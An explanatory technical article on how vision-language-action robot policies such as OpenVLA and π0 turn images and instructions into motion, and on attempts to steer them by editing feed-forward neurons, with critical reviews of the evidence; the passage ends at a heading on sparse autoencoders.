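# Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models

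## How a vision-language-action model turns images and words into robot motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, which already answers questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The finished network is a policy, the robotics term for any rule or network that chooses a robot's next action from what it observes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how they lead to its output. If some of the numbers in a VLA represent speed, height, or the object to pick up, then changing them while the robot runs might change what the robot does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, published by Häon,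 Stocking and colleagues in August 2025, was the first paper to try this.

Google introduced the vision-language-action model, and the name, with RT-2 in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how it worked. Google gave the model a camera image and asked what the robot should do to complete a task, such as moving a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph stood on the counter. The model returned a string of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", in which three numbers set the gripper's target position, three set its rotation and the last set how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model was asked the same question again, dozens of times for one task. Swift did not appear in any robot recording, so the model's knowledge of her came from the web data used to train the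 underlying vision-language model. That knowledge is the reason to expect human-recognisable concepts inside a network that outputs only motion.

### One control step, from picture to movement

OpenVLA, from June 2024, is the easiest model to follow through a single step because its weights and code are public. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists it as the first fully open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

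The model takes one image of 224 by 224 pixels and one instruction. A vision encoder cuts the image into 256 patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an encoder with two parts, SigLIP, which supplies information about what things are, and DINOv2, which adds spatial detail. A small network, the projector, then maps the patch vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. A tokeniser splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token also becomes a vector. The language model receives the patch vectors followed by the word vectors in a single sequence. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives the history length as one, so the model has no memory of earlier images and relies only on the current image and the instruction.

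The row of vectors now enters the backbone, the pretrained part of the network that processes images and instruction together. In OpenVLA the backbone's language model is Llama 2, a transformer with 32 layers. Each position in the row carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(h').$$

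Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over the positions before it, and adds a weighted sum of what they hold. This is how the place in the row where a movement will appear picks up information from the patches that show the basket and from the word "basket". The feed-forward layer (FFN) works on one position at a time. Häon and colleagues write it as a sum,

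$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is a number saying how active neuron $i$ is for this input, and $w_i$ is a fixed vector, the value vector of that neuron. So the layer has a stock of fixed vectors and the input determines how much of each goes into the stream. All of these contributions simply add up, which is what makes the residual stream such a convenient place for a researcher to add something too.

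After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry and selects the entry with the highest score. In a language model, that entry would be a piece of a word. OpenVLA instead uses the 256 least-used entries of the Llama vocabulary to stand for movements, because the tokeniser reserved only 100 spare slots. Each of these action tokens stands for a small range of one component of the movement. The ranges evenly divide the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so that a few extreme movements do not make every range wider. If a robot's forward motion per step ran from −2 to +2 centimetres between those percentiles, each token would cover about 0.16 millimetres, and token 200 would mean roughly 1.1 centimetres forward.

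Each action requires seven of these tokens: three for position, three for orientation, and one for the gripper. The model generates them one at a time, adding each to its input before predicting the next. Training rewards only the exact token, so the objective does not account for the fact that tokens 200 and 201 represent nearly the same movement.

### Three ways of producing the action

OpenVLA is slow because each action takes seven passes through a large network. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) measured 0.24 seconds per action on an A100 processor, or about four actions a second, while many two-armed robots need 25 to 50. Most later designs address this problem, and nearly all of them output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, at once.

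Some models keep the discrete tokens and compress them. π0-FAST, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence in early 2025, applies a discrete cosine transform (the operation behind JPEG images) to a whole chunk and encodes the result as tokens, using far fewer than one per number. The model still generates the tokens in sequence, and Kim and colleagues cite a wait of 750 milliseconds between chunks.

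OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim and colleagues built in February 2025, drops the tokens. They put blank slots at the end of the row, let every slot attend to every other, and replaced the vocabulary scores with a small network that outputs the movements as decimal numbers. Training minimises the average absolute difference from the demonstrated movement (L1 regression). One pass outputs seven numbers for each of eight time steps, and throughput rises 26-fold. With the same camera input, the success rate on a simulated benchmark rose from 76.5% to 90.2% after the switch to parallel chunks, and to 95.3% once the outputs were continuous.

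Flow matching is the method of π0, which Physical Intelligence released in October 2024, and of most of its successors. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined a 3-billion-parameter backbone, PaliGemma, to an action expert of 300 million parameters, a separate set of transformer weights that handles the robot's state and movements while attending to the backbone. The expert starts from random noise and turns it into a chunk of 50 movements over ten small steps. To train it, take a recorded chunk $A$, some noise $\epsilon$ and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

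$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon.$$

The network receives the mixture together with the observation $o$ (images, instruction and joint angles), and learns to output the velocity $A - \epsilon$, which points from the noise to the recorded movement. (Black and colleagues print the target as $\epsilon - A$, but their own rule for generating actions only works with the opposite sign.) At run time the expert repeats

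$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1.$$

For example, if the movement is a single number, the noise is −0.4 and the right movement is 0.6, then the velocity is 1.0 and ten steps of 0.1 cover the distance. A real network's velocity changes along the way, since many movements are still compatible with the noise in the early steps. The backbone runs only once per chunk, because the expert reuses the backbone's stored attention values at all ten steps. A change in the backbone therefore enters the computation once per chunk, while a change in the expert can enter at every step.

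The usual argument for flow matching is that it can represent several good answers. If demonstrators grasped a mug sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right, flow matching can produce either grasp, depending on the noise it starts from, whereas regression has to output one compromise. The argument is sensible, but the benchmark results give it little support. When Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA with diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, it scored 95.4%, against 95.3% with regression.

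Designs also differ in how the action expert uses the backbone. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes the π0.5 expert as attending to the backbone at every layer, while the expert in SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter model, alternates between attending to the backbone and attending to its own movements. GR00T N1.5, a 3-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, uses a diffusion transformer as its action expert. The word "token" can be confusing in this literature because Black and colleagues use it for any slot in the row. Papers on π0 and π0.5 therefore refer to 50 action tokens per chunk, even though these tokens are not vocabulary entries.

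A model can also mix these categories. π0.7, from April 2026, uses flow matching when it runs, but Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) train its backbone to predict FAST tokens and block the expert's training signal from reaching the backbone.

| Model | Date | Parameters | How it outputs actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | billions | discrete tokens |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 7 billion | discrete tokens |
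| π0 | October 2024 | 3.3 billion | flow matching |
| π0-FAST | early 2025 | 3 billion | compressed discrete tokens |
| OpenVLA-OFT | February 2025 | 7 billion | direct regression |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 3 billion | flow matching |
| SmolVLA | June 2025 | 450 million | flow matching |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2025 | 3 billion | diffusion transformer |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | 5 billion | flow matching |
| NEO-VLA | November 2026 | 2 billion (backbone) | flow matching |

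Only the bottom two rows are recent by the standards of late 2026. Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π*0.6 in November 2025, and then with π0.7. In October 2026 it began offering its latest models through a hosted service. Customers upload data, fine-tune a model and receive actions over the network, according to the company's announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which also links to π0 and π0.5 as open code. Editing activations requires access to a model's internals while it runs, so interpretability research has mostly stayed with the open models of 2024 and 2025. These models are not tiny by current standards. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) reports that most backbones in use have between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

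### Training on demonstrations

A VLA goes through several rounds of training. The backbone first learns from images and text on the web. The VLA then trains on a large mixture of robot recordings, mostly of people operating robots by remote control. OpenVLA used 970,000 episodes, and π0 used over 10,000 hours. In this stage the network learns to imitate the operator: given what the robot observed at some moment, it should output what the operator did next. This stage took two weeks on 64 A100 processors for OpenVLA.

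The last round of training is fine-tuning on a smaller set of demonstrations for a particular robot and set of tasks. Black and colleagues argue that a policy needs both stages of robot training, because clean demonstrations contain too few mistakes to teach recovery, while the broad mixture alone produces slow and clumsy behaviour. Fine-tuning can also remove abilities the model already had. The developers of NEO-VLA, a model without a separate vision encoder, found that it could no longer understand or produce text after training on robot data alone. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) reports that success on a test with randomised scenes was 10.7% after such training and 69.4% when the team mixed in image-and-text data. Researchers therefore need to check whether each fine-tuned policy retains concepts learned from the web.

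### Rollouts and the LIBERO suites

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first image until the robot succeeds or runs out of time, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that end in success. Most of the results on steering come from rollouts in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with a single Franka Panda arm on which a typical instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Researchers mainly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations:

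- Spatial varies the layout of the scene.
- Object varies which object the robot has to handle.
- Goal varies what the robot should achieve. The picture alone often leaves the task open here, so the instruction matters more than in the other suites.
- Long contains tasks with several stages.

The success rates below, in percent, come from Kim and colleagues for the first four models and from Grant and colleagues for π0.5 and SmolVLA. OpenVLA had one camera. The π0 models and OpenVLA-OFT in this comparison also had a wrist camera, so the way they output actions doesn't explain the whole gap between them and OpenVLA.

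| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| π0-FAST | 96.4 | 96.8 | 88.6 | 60.2 | 85.5 |
| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| π0.5 | 92.8 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 86.0 | 89.9 |
| SmolVLA | 65.6 | 87.6 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 67.3 |

New models still report LIBERO scores (NEO-VLA reached 95.3% in November 2026), but there is little room left for improvement. The scores are also easy to overinterpret. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on each suite separately and tested it on the tasks in the demonstrations. Policies that score above 90% can fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres.

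### Features, and what it means to steer one

The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a set of directions, that stands for some quantity or concept. The idea that networks store concepts this way goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis: if a policy represents "fast" at all, there should be a direction along which activations lie further out when the motion is fast. Activation steering means changing activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour without retraining. In the simplest version a researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction:

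$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v.$$

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per position, the current activation is $h = (3, 1)$, and speed has the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The amount of speed in the activation is the dot product, $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Adding $2v$ changes the activation to $(4.2, 2.6)$ and raises the dot product by 2, to 4.6. Anything the network stores at right angles to $v$ is unchanged. But if height has the direction $(1, 0)$, the same edit also raises height from 3 to 4.2, because the two directions are not at right angles, and the robot may lift its arm as well as speed up.

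Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the layers after the edit are not linear, so the arithmetic guarantees only how the activation changes where the edit is made. The robot's response has to be tested by experiment. A small $\alpha$ may do nothing. A large one can produce an off-distribution activation, unlike any that occurs in normal operation, and the robot may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to speed. This is why careful studies include a norm-matched random control, which is an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the random edit slows the arm just as much, the result is not evidence that the "slow" direction specifically controls speed.

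In a classical robot controller, an engineer specifies the geometry of the arm and the law that drives its motors, and top speed is an adjustable parameter. Häon and colleagues and Grant and colleagues both start from the problem that a VLA has nothing comparable, and its failures can be observed but not traced to a line in a model. The usual remedy is more data. Physical Intelligence describes its customers collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot, and using the failures to choose the next demonstrations. Steering would be a quicker way to adjust the robot's behavior, and perhaps a way to diagnose failures. It would not guarantee a maximum speed as a classical controller does, because a learned direction for speed has no built-in limit.

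Prompting is an alternative to editing the network's internals. The prompts of π0.7 can include lines for speed, quality and mistakes. Ai and colleagues trained the model on recordings with matching labels, so a user can ask in text for a fast, clean attempt. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents this as the way to specify how the robot should do a task as well as which task to do. It works only for qualities that somebody labelled before training, so internal edits are more interesting for unlabelled qualities.

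### Where robots differ from language models

Nearly all the steering methods come from work on language models, where a researcher can add a vector and read the reply to see what changed. A VLA outputs displacements and joint angles, and a researcher can't tell from these numbers alone whether the edit made the robot "careful". The researcher has to pick a physical measurement such as speed, lift height or success, and that measurement can be misleading. For example, speed can increase because the gripper missed the cup and swept across the table.

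Errors also accumulate, because every action changes what the camera sees next. If each step carried a 1% risk of a slip that the policy could not repair, only about 13% of 200-step rollouts would succeed. Predicting actions in chunks, together with parallel decoding, raised OpenVLA's success on the Long suite from 53.7% to 86.5%, and Kim and colleagues suspect that chunks helped partly by reducing compounding errors. However, the robot moves without fresh visual input while it executes a chunk. π0.7 runs 15 or 25 of its 50 predicted steps before it switches to a new prediction, which is up to half a second on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. Some policies also make poor use of new images. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a VLA called RDT-1B missed the bowl and kept pouring ingredients into empty space. In steering experiments, the feedback from actions to images soon gives the edited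 and unedited rollouts different input, and after that a difference between their actions no longer measures the edit alone.

Testing an edit therefore takes many complete rollouts. At a true success rate of 90%, 50 rollouts leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and 500 rollouts leave about 2.6. Simulation makes such numbers practical, and Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts. On their physical arm, they ran only 23 to 26 for each condition of their main test. At that sample size, a result of 18 out of 26 has a 95% confidence interval from 50.0% to 83.5%.

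## Steering through single neurons in the feed-forward layers

Häon and colleagues steer a policy by changing the activations of single neurons in the feed-forward layers of its backbone. They chose single neurons mainly because a neuron's weights suggest a name for it without any robot data. The usual alternative, a sparse autoencoder, can pick out concepts spread across many neurons, but training one requires a lot of recorded activations. Open robot datasets are small and unlikely to cover everything the backbone learned from the web.

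### Naming a neuron by the words it promotes

A feed-forward layer outputs a sum of the rows $w_i$ of its last weight matrix, each scaled by its neuron's activation $f_i(x)$. These rows, called value vectors, are fixed, so a researcher can read them without running the model. OpenVLA has about 352,000 of them across its 32 layers.

The way of naming them comes from research on language models. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used the fact that a value vector lies in the same space as the residual stream. The model's output step, which turns the final vector into vocabulary scores, therefore works on a value vector too. Write $u_t$ for the output vector of vocabulary entry $t$, so that the score of $t$ is $u_t \cdot h$. When neuron $i$ adds its contribution to $h$, the score becomes

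$$u_t \cdot \big(h + f_i(x)\, w_i\big) = u_t \cdot h + f_i(x)\,(u_t \cdot w_i).$$

The factor $u_t \cdot w_i$ does not depend on the input, so anyone with the weights can compute it for every entry in the vocabulary and see which entries score highest. For one neuron in GPT-2, an early language model, the top entries include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", which makes the neuron fairly easy to label.

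Most neurons are harder to name. In a study by Geva and colleagues, graduate students examined the top 30 entries of 280 value vectors from two language models, counting a pattern only if at least four entries shared it. In GPT-2, the students linked 37% of the top entries to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the other model, trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The lists therefore carry information, but people also find patterns in random vectors fairly often.

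The formula covers only the direct route from a neuron to the output. Every later layer also reads the residual stream and can substantially change a neuron's contribution before the output step. In OpenVLA, 29 layers follow a neuron in the third layer. Geva and colleagues also warn that several value vectors together may have a meaning that none of them has alone.

They did show that the names can help change behaviour. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text from GPT-2, they took ten neurons hand-picked for words like "safe" and "thank" and set their activations to 3, a high value for that model. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they chose ten neurons with an automatic toxicity scorer instead, toxic completions fell only to 52.7%, so the choice of neurons matters a lot.

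### Overriding neurons in a robot policy

Häon and colleagues took this edit over almost unchanged. They choose a set $S$ of neurons whose top entries fit a concept such as "slow", and hold their activations at a constant $\alpha$ while the robot runs:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S \\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Subtracting the layer's ordinary output from its new output gives the change in the residual stream:

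$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i.$$

Setting neurons to $\alpha$ is a little different from adding a fixed multiple of a direction, because the size of the change depends on how active the neurons already were. Overriding a neuron that is already at $\alpha$ changes nothing. The override also stops the chosen neurons from responding to the situation. A "slow" neuron held at 10 stays at 10 both while the arm crosses empty space and while the gripper closes on a cup.

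Take a layer with two neurons and a residual stream of two numbers. The value vectors are $w_1 = (2, 0)$ and $w_2 = (-1, 1)$. The word "fast" has the output vector $(1, 0)$ and the word "mug" has $(0, 1)$. Neuron 1 scores 2 for "fast" and 0 for "mug", so its name is "fast". Neuron 2 scores −1 and 1, so its name is "mug". Suppose that the current image gives activations of 0.5 and 1. The layer then outputs

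$$0.5\,(2, 0) + 1\,(-1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

Holding the "fast" neuron at $\alpha = 3$ changes this to

$$3\,(2, 0) + 1\,(-1, 1) = (5, 1),$$

a shift of $(5, 0)$, which is $(3 - 0.5)\,w_1$ as the formula requires.

Whether the robot moves faster depends on the action tokens' output vectors. Suppose this is the last layer, the rest of the stream is zero, and the robot chooses between two action tokens, a short step with output vector $(0.1, 0.9)$ and a long step with $(0.4, 0.5)$. Before the edit, the short step scores higher, 0.9 to 0.5. After it, the long step scores higher, 2.5 to 1.4, but only because its vector points partly in the same direction as "fast". If that vector were $(0, 0.5)$, the long step would still score 0.5 after the edit, and the robot would keep taking short steps.

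Even when a word correctly names a neuron, steering through that neuron works only if the policy also connects the word with the movement, either in the output vectors or somewhere in the later layers. Training gives no direct reason to expect this connection, because a VLA learns to reproduce action tokens and gets no feedback about what those tokens do to the arm.

### What robot training leaves in the neurons

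Since a VLA outputs only movements, its neurons could simply have lost their word meanings. Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma, and ten from each layer of the π0 policy that starts from it. They applied the same rule, that at least 4 of the top 30 tokens must share a pattern. A pattern counted as non-semantic if a shallow rule could explain it, such as words starting with the same three letters, and as semantic otherwise. PaliGemma has a neuron in layer 14 for computer mice and keyboards. In the robot policy, one neuron in layer 15 promotes "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and one in layer 18 promotes Spanish given names. Semantic patterns were about as common in the robot policy as in the original model. (The lists for the robot policy include action tokens, which the flow-matching π0 lacks, so the model was evidently π0-FAST.)

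The rates could stay similar even if individual neurons changed meaning, because some could lose a concept while others gained one. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on robots that navigate buildings, looked at particular words instead. It compared a navigation model called DualVLN with Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model it is built on, by counting the value vectors in each layer that had "forward", "left", "right", "stop" or an arrow symbol among their top 20 tokens. DualVLN learned to output arrows but kept the neurons for the direction words. Fine-tuning mostly added neurons for the arrows, particularly in the last layers.

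Häon and colleagues looked at the top 100 tokens of the value vectors in each layer of OpenVLA and π0. Action tokens made up at least a few percent of them in every layer, and the largest share in the last. OpenVLA's 256 action tokens are 0.8% of its 32,000-entry vocabulary, so a few percent is more than chance would give. Häon and colleagues conclude that a VLA refines its movements from the earliest layers on, with no sharp switch from working out the task to working out the movement. That may be right, but we can't tell from these counts, which describe only the weights, how active the early neurons are during a rollout or whether any movement depends on them.

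Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a dataset of demonstrations on a standard robot platform, by testing whether each token had become more or less common in the top-100 lists. Nearly all of the largest changes were in action tokens. Action tokens were also less evenly distributed in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. The 200 most frequent words in the DROID instructions became 1.2 times as common on average, but their average z-score was only 1.0, which would not be significant for a single word.

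### Fast, slow and up in simulation

The first steering experiments used OpenVLA on the LIBERO Long suite. Häon and colleagues hand-picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 neurons, held them at values between 2 and 20, and ran ten rollouts on each of the ten tasks for every setting. The arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" clusters, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting.

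The effect sizes varied widely around the average, with Cohen's $d$ (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) ranging from −0.091 to 1.419. The highest value is a very large effect, but the lowest is close to zero and has the wrong sign, so in at least one comparison the "fast" neurons did not speed the arm up. Häon and colleagues nonetheless report $p < 0.001$ for all ten comparisons. If they computed $d$ on the paired differences, an effect of 0.091 would need about 1,300 pairs to reach that level, and each setting had only 100 rollouts. They probably treated single time steps as pairs. Consecutive steps in a rollout resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent gives p-values that are far too small.

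The comparison is also between "fast" and "slow" edits, with no unedited baseline, so the 27.73% difference could come from the "slow" edit alone. Häon and colleagues give no results for random neurons and no success rates for these runs, so we can't tell whether the arm did the task faster or missed the object and kept moving.

They then tested where in the network the edit matters. This time they chose the neurons with an algorithm that represented each value vector by a weighted average of the output vectors of its top five tokens, grouped similar averages into clusters of 10, 20 or 40, and picked the cluster closest to the word "up". They did this separately for neurons from the first half of the layers, the second half, and all layers.

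| Layers that supplied the "up" neurons | Average displacement |
| --- | --- |
| Early half | 0.007 |
| Late half | 0.086 |
| All layers | 0.098 |

Early edits had almost no effect, and edits to neurons from all layers had nearly the same effect as late edits ($d = -0.062$) because they mostly changed late neurons. Häon and colleagues list the ten neurons of one all-layer "up" cluster, and nine of them are in the late half of the network.

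Häon and colleagues interpret the weak early result as evidence that the model represents motion mainly in its last stages. It could equally reflect a limit of the naming method, since a vocabulary list describes a neuron's direct effect on the output, and an early neuron's signal still has to pass through most of the network. They also report displacement along the Y axis, but the vertical axis in LIBERO's simulator is normally Z, so the numbers may not measure upward movement unless they relabelled the axes.

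### Low, high, slow and fast on a real arm

For the physical trials they used π0-FAST on a UR5, a common industrial arm. The model had not been trained on their particular robot setup and could not do the tasks without fine-tuning, so they recorded their own demonstrations. In 75 of them the robot put a toy penguin in a basket, carrying it low in 25, at medium height in 25 and high in 25. In another 120 it put a toy seal on a blue or a white plate at slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions mentioned neither height nor speed, so every penguin episode had the same label, "place penguin in basket".

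For each concept, they searched the top-ten lists for keywords and chose the six neurons with the most matches. The keywords for height were "low" and "high". For speed, they used "slow" and "safe" for one edit and "fast" and "risk" for the other. All edits held the six neurons at 10. They compared the edits with three baselines: no edit, six random neurons held at the same value, and a changed instruction such as "low place penguin in basket". Each condition had ten rollouts.

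The "low" edit produced the lowest carries and the "slow" edit the smallest movements. Both had more effect than adding the same words to the instruction, and editing random neurons made little difference. However, the "high" and "fast" edits gave much the same results as no edit. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal behaviour as high and fast. These edits would have had little room to increase height or speed if the unedited policy was already near the top of the range in its demonstrations, but nobody has tested this explanation.

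The choice of neurons may be part of the problem. For one neuron in the "high" cluster, three of the top tokens are forms of "low". For one in the "low" cluster, six are forms of "low" and three are forms of "high". Words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences, and a neuron that promotes both may represent height in general rather than high or low. Half of the neurons in the "slow" cluster are for "safe". Häon and colleagues mention the related risk that a single cluster mixes "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

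Another possibility is that the "slow" edit acts directly on action tokens. One of its six neurons has four action tokens among its top ten entries, along with "slow" and "slowly". Holding that neuron at 10 raises the scores of those four tokens, regardless of how the model represents the word "slow". If the tokens encode small movements, the edit would slow the arm without involving a general concept of slowness. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by removing the action-token component from the value vector and repeating the edit.

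The random baseline is also weaker than it looks. PaliGemma's language model has 18 layers with 16,384 neurons each. If the index numbers follow the order of the layers, 21 of the 24 neurons in the four edits are in the last four layers, whereas a random draw of six neurons from the whole network would include only one or two from those layers. The OpenVLA results showed that edits to early layers have little effect. Häon and colleagues drew six random neurons once and used them throughout. A fairer control would draw random neurons from the same layers as the edit, match its total size, and repeat the draw several times.

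The speed test has a more basic limitation, which is that the robot executed only the unedited actions, whereas in the height test it executed the edited ones. At every step of the speed test, the computer calculated the actions for all conditions from the same images, and speed was measured as the distance between successive positions that the edited model would have commanded. Using the same images isolates the effect of the edit, but it leaves open whether a robot under the "slow" edit would keep moving slowly once its own actions determined the images it received, and whether it would finish the task. The project page by Häon and colleagues has videos labelled as steered slow and fast runs on the UR5, but without measurements.

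The demonstrations already contained the behaviours that the edits were supposed to produce. Häon and colleagues arranged this on purpose, to test whether a word-based edit could bring out a variation that no instruction in the fine-tuning data had named. The "low" result suggests that it can. But the edit selected among ways of carrying a penguin that were already in the demonstrations, so the trials don't show whether the same method could make a robot carry things lower than any demonstration did.

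### Tests by other groups

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest retest of the simulations. The retest used fine-tuned OpenVLA policies on all four LIBERO suites, with 20 rollouts per task, and measured task success as well as motion. The table gives the gripper's average height in metres and average speed in centimetres per second.

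| Suite | Height, no edit | Height, α = 10 | Height, α = 20 | Speed, no edit | Speed, α = 10 | Speed, α = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 1.068 | 1.073 | 1.058 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 |
| Object | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.203 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 10.2 |
| Goal | 1.056 | 1.057 | 1.041 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Long | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.723 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.7 |

An edit meant to raise the arm lowered it slightly in every suite at $\alpha = 20$ and made almost no difference at $\alpha = 10$. An edit meant to speed the arm up slowed it down in two of the four suites at the higher setting. Success fell from 71.4% without an edit to 27.4% with the strong height edit and to under 2% with the strong speed edit. Häon and colleagues tested settings up to 20 on the same model and Long suite, so some of the extra displacement they found may well have come from rollouts that were failing.

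Babu and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiment exactly. Their own method selects ten neurons using the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward" together. If their fixed-strength runs used those neurons, the height edit activated "down" along with "up", so a null result would be unsurprising. Their results also vary by benchmark. On simulated tasks based on another dataset, BridgeData V2, the strong edit raised average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 centimetres per second, while success dropped from 40% to 14.9%.

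Babu and colleagues blame the constant $\alpha$ and replace it with controllers that adjust the strength at every step according to how far the arm is from a target height or speed. When steering height, a standard feedback controller kept success at about 71%, but the average height stayed within 4 millimetres of the unedited policy's in every suite, so the controller avoided the damage without raising the arm. They also argue that a policy cannot compute speed within one pass because it receives only the current image. That seems only partly true for OpenVLA. The model cannot determine how fast the arm is moving now, but it outputs a displacement for each step, and the size of that displacement largely sets the speed.

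Babu and colleagues' criticism of the height measure in the UR5 trials is more convincing. Häon and colleagues recorded the maximum height, which can simply reflect where the arm started. Babu and colleagues prefer the 95th percentile of height and a measure of how long and how far the arm stays above a threshold. Even by the 95th percentile, Babu and colleagues' own strong height edit raised the arm in only one suite, by 7 millimetres.

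A reproduction on a physical robot also gave a negative result. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to move the arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot towards red or yellow chips on a table. They found six value vectors in the backbone for words like "red", "crimson" and "scarlet", and six for words like "yellow", "gold" and "amber". With the instruction fixed at "Approach the chips", they held one cluster or the other at 10 and compared the results with those from six random vectors. They ran ten rollouts per condition, with chip positions balanced, and measured how much closer the gripper came to the red chips than to the yellow ones. The results for the colour neurons overlapped with those for the random ones, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better than either.

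That contradicts the UR5 finding that edits worked better than prompts, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Jin and colleagues tried to choose a target, whereas Häon and colleagues tried to change the manner of a movement. The fine-tuning instructions used by Jin and colleagues had named the colour, so their prompt baseline used wording familiar from training, while "low place penguin in basket" was new to the UR5 policy. π0.5 also produces its movements by flow matching in the action expert, so a change in the backbone can affect them only through what the expert receives from it.

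In π0-FAST and OpenVLA, the vocabulary includes action tokens, so a value vector can directly affect their scores. In π0.5, a value vector has no such direct effect on the flow-matching output, and the list of tokens it promotes describes an output that the robot never uses. Jin and colleagues argue more generally that because actions are in a control space, projecting a direction onto words no longer shows what it does. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* gives a similar warning about methods that assume a single output matrix and a target token that can be checked. These methods still produce plausible numbers on many VLAs, but the numbers no longer mean what they meant for a language model.

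The evidence that word-based edits can affect actions outside the vocabulary comes from a single test on DualVLN, in which a diffusion policy generates the motion. In two edits, Makowski and colleagues held neurons for the wanted direction at 10 and pushed neurons for the competing direction the opposite way. Favouring "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. Favouring "forward" over turning increased forward moves by only 3.2%, and reduced left turns by 19.3% and right turns by 0.8%. The changes fit the intended direction or are close to neutral, but they come from five episodes, with no random neurons for comparison.

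## Training sparse autoencoders on a robot policy

Some of the neurons that Häon and colleagues chose for "high" also promoted "low". Neurons that mix several quantities are common in trained networks, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to superposition. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates (the individual numbers in an activation), so each coordinate carries parts of many quantities and each quantity spreads over several coordinates.

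Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the policy represents three quantities in it. The gripper closing has the direction $v_1 = (1, 0)$, the arm moving left has $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, and the arm moving right has $v_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The first coordinate goes up when the gripper closes and down when the arm moves to either side, so it doesn't represent any single quantity. If the gripper closes with strength 1.2 while the arm moves left with strength 2, the activation is $1.2\,v_1 + 2\,v_2 = (0, 1.6)$, and the first coordinate is zero although both quantities are active. Three directions can still share two coordinates without much confusion if usually only one is active at a time.

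A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from recorded activations, without labels. It relies on the same assumption, that only a few quantities are active at once.

### Encoder, TopK rule and decoder

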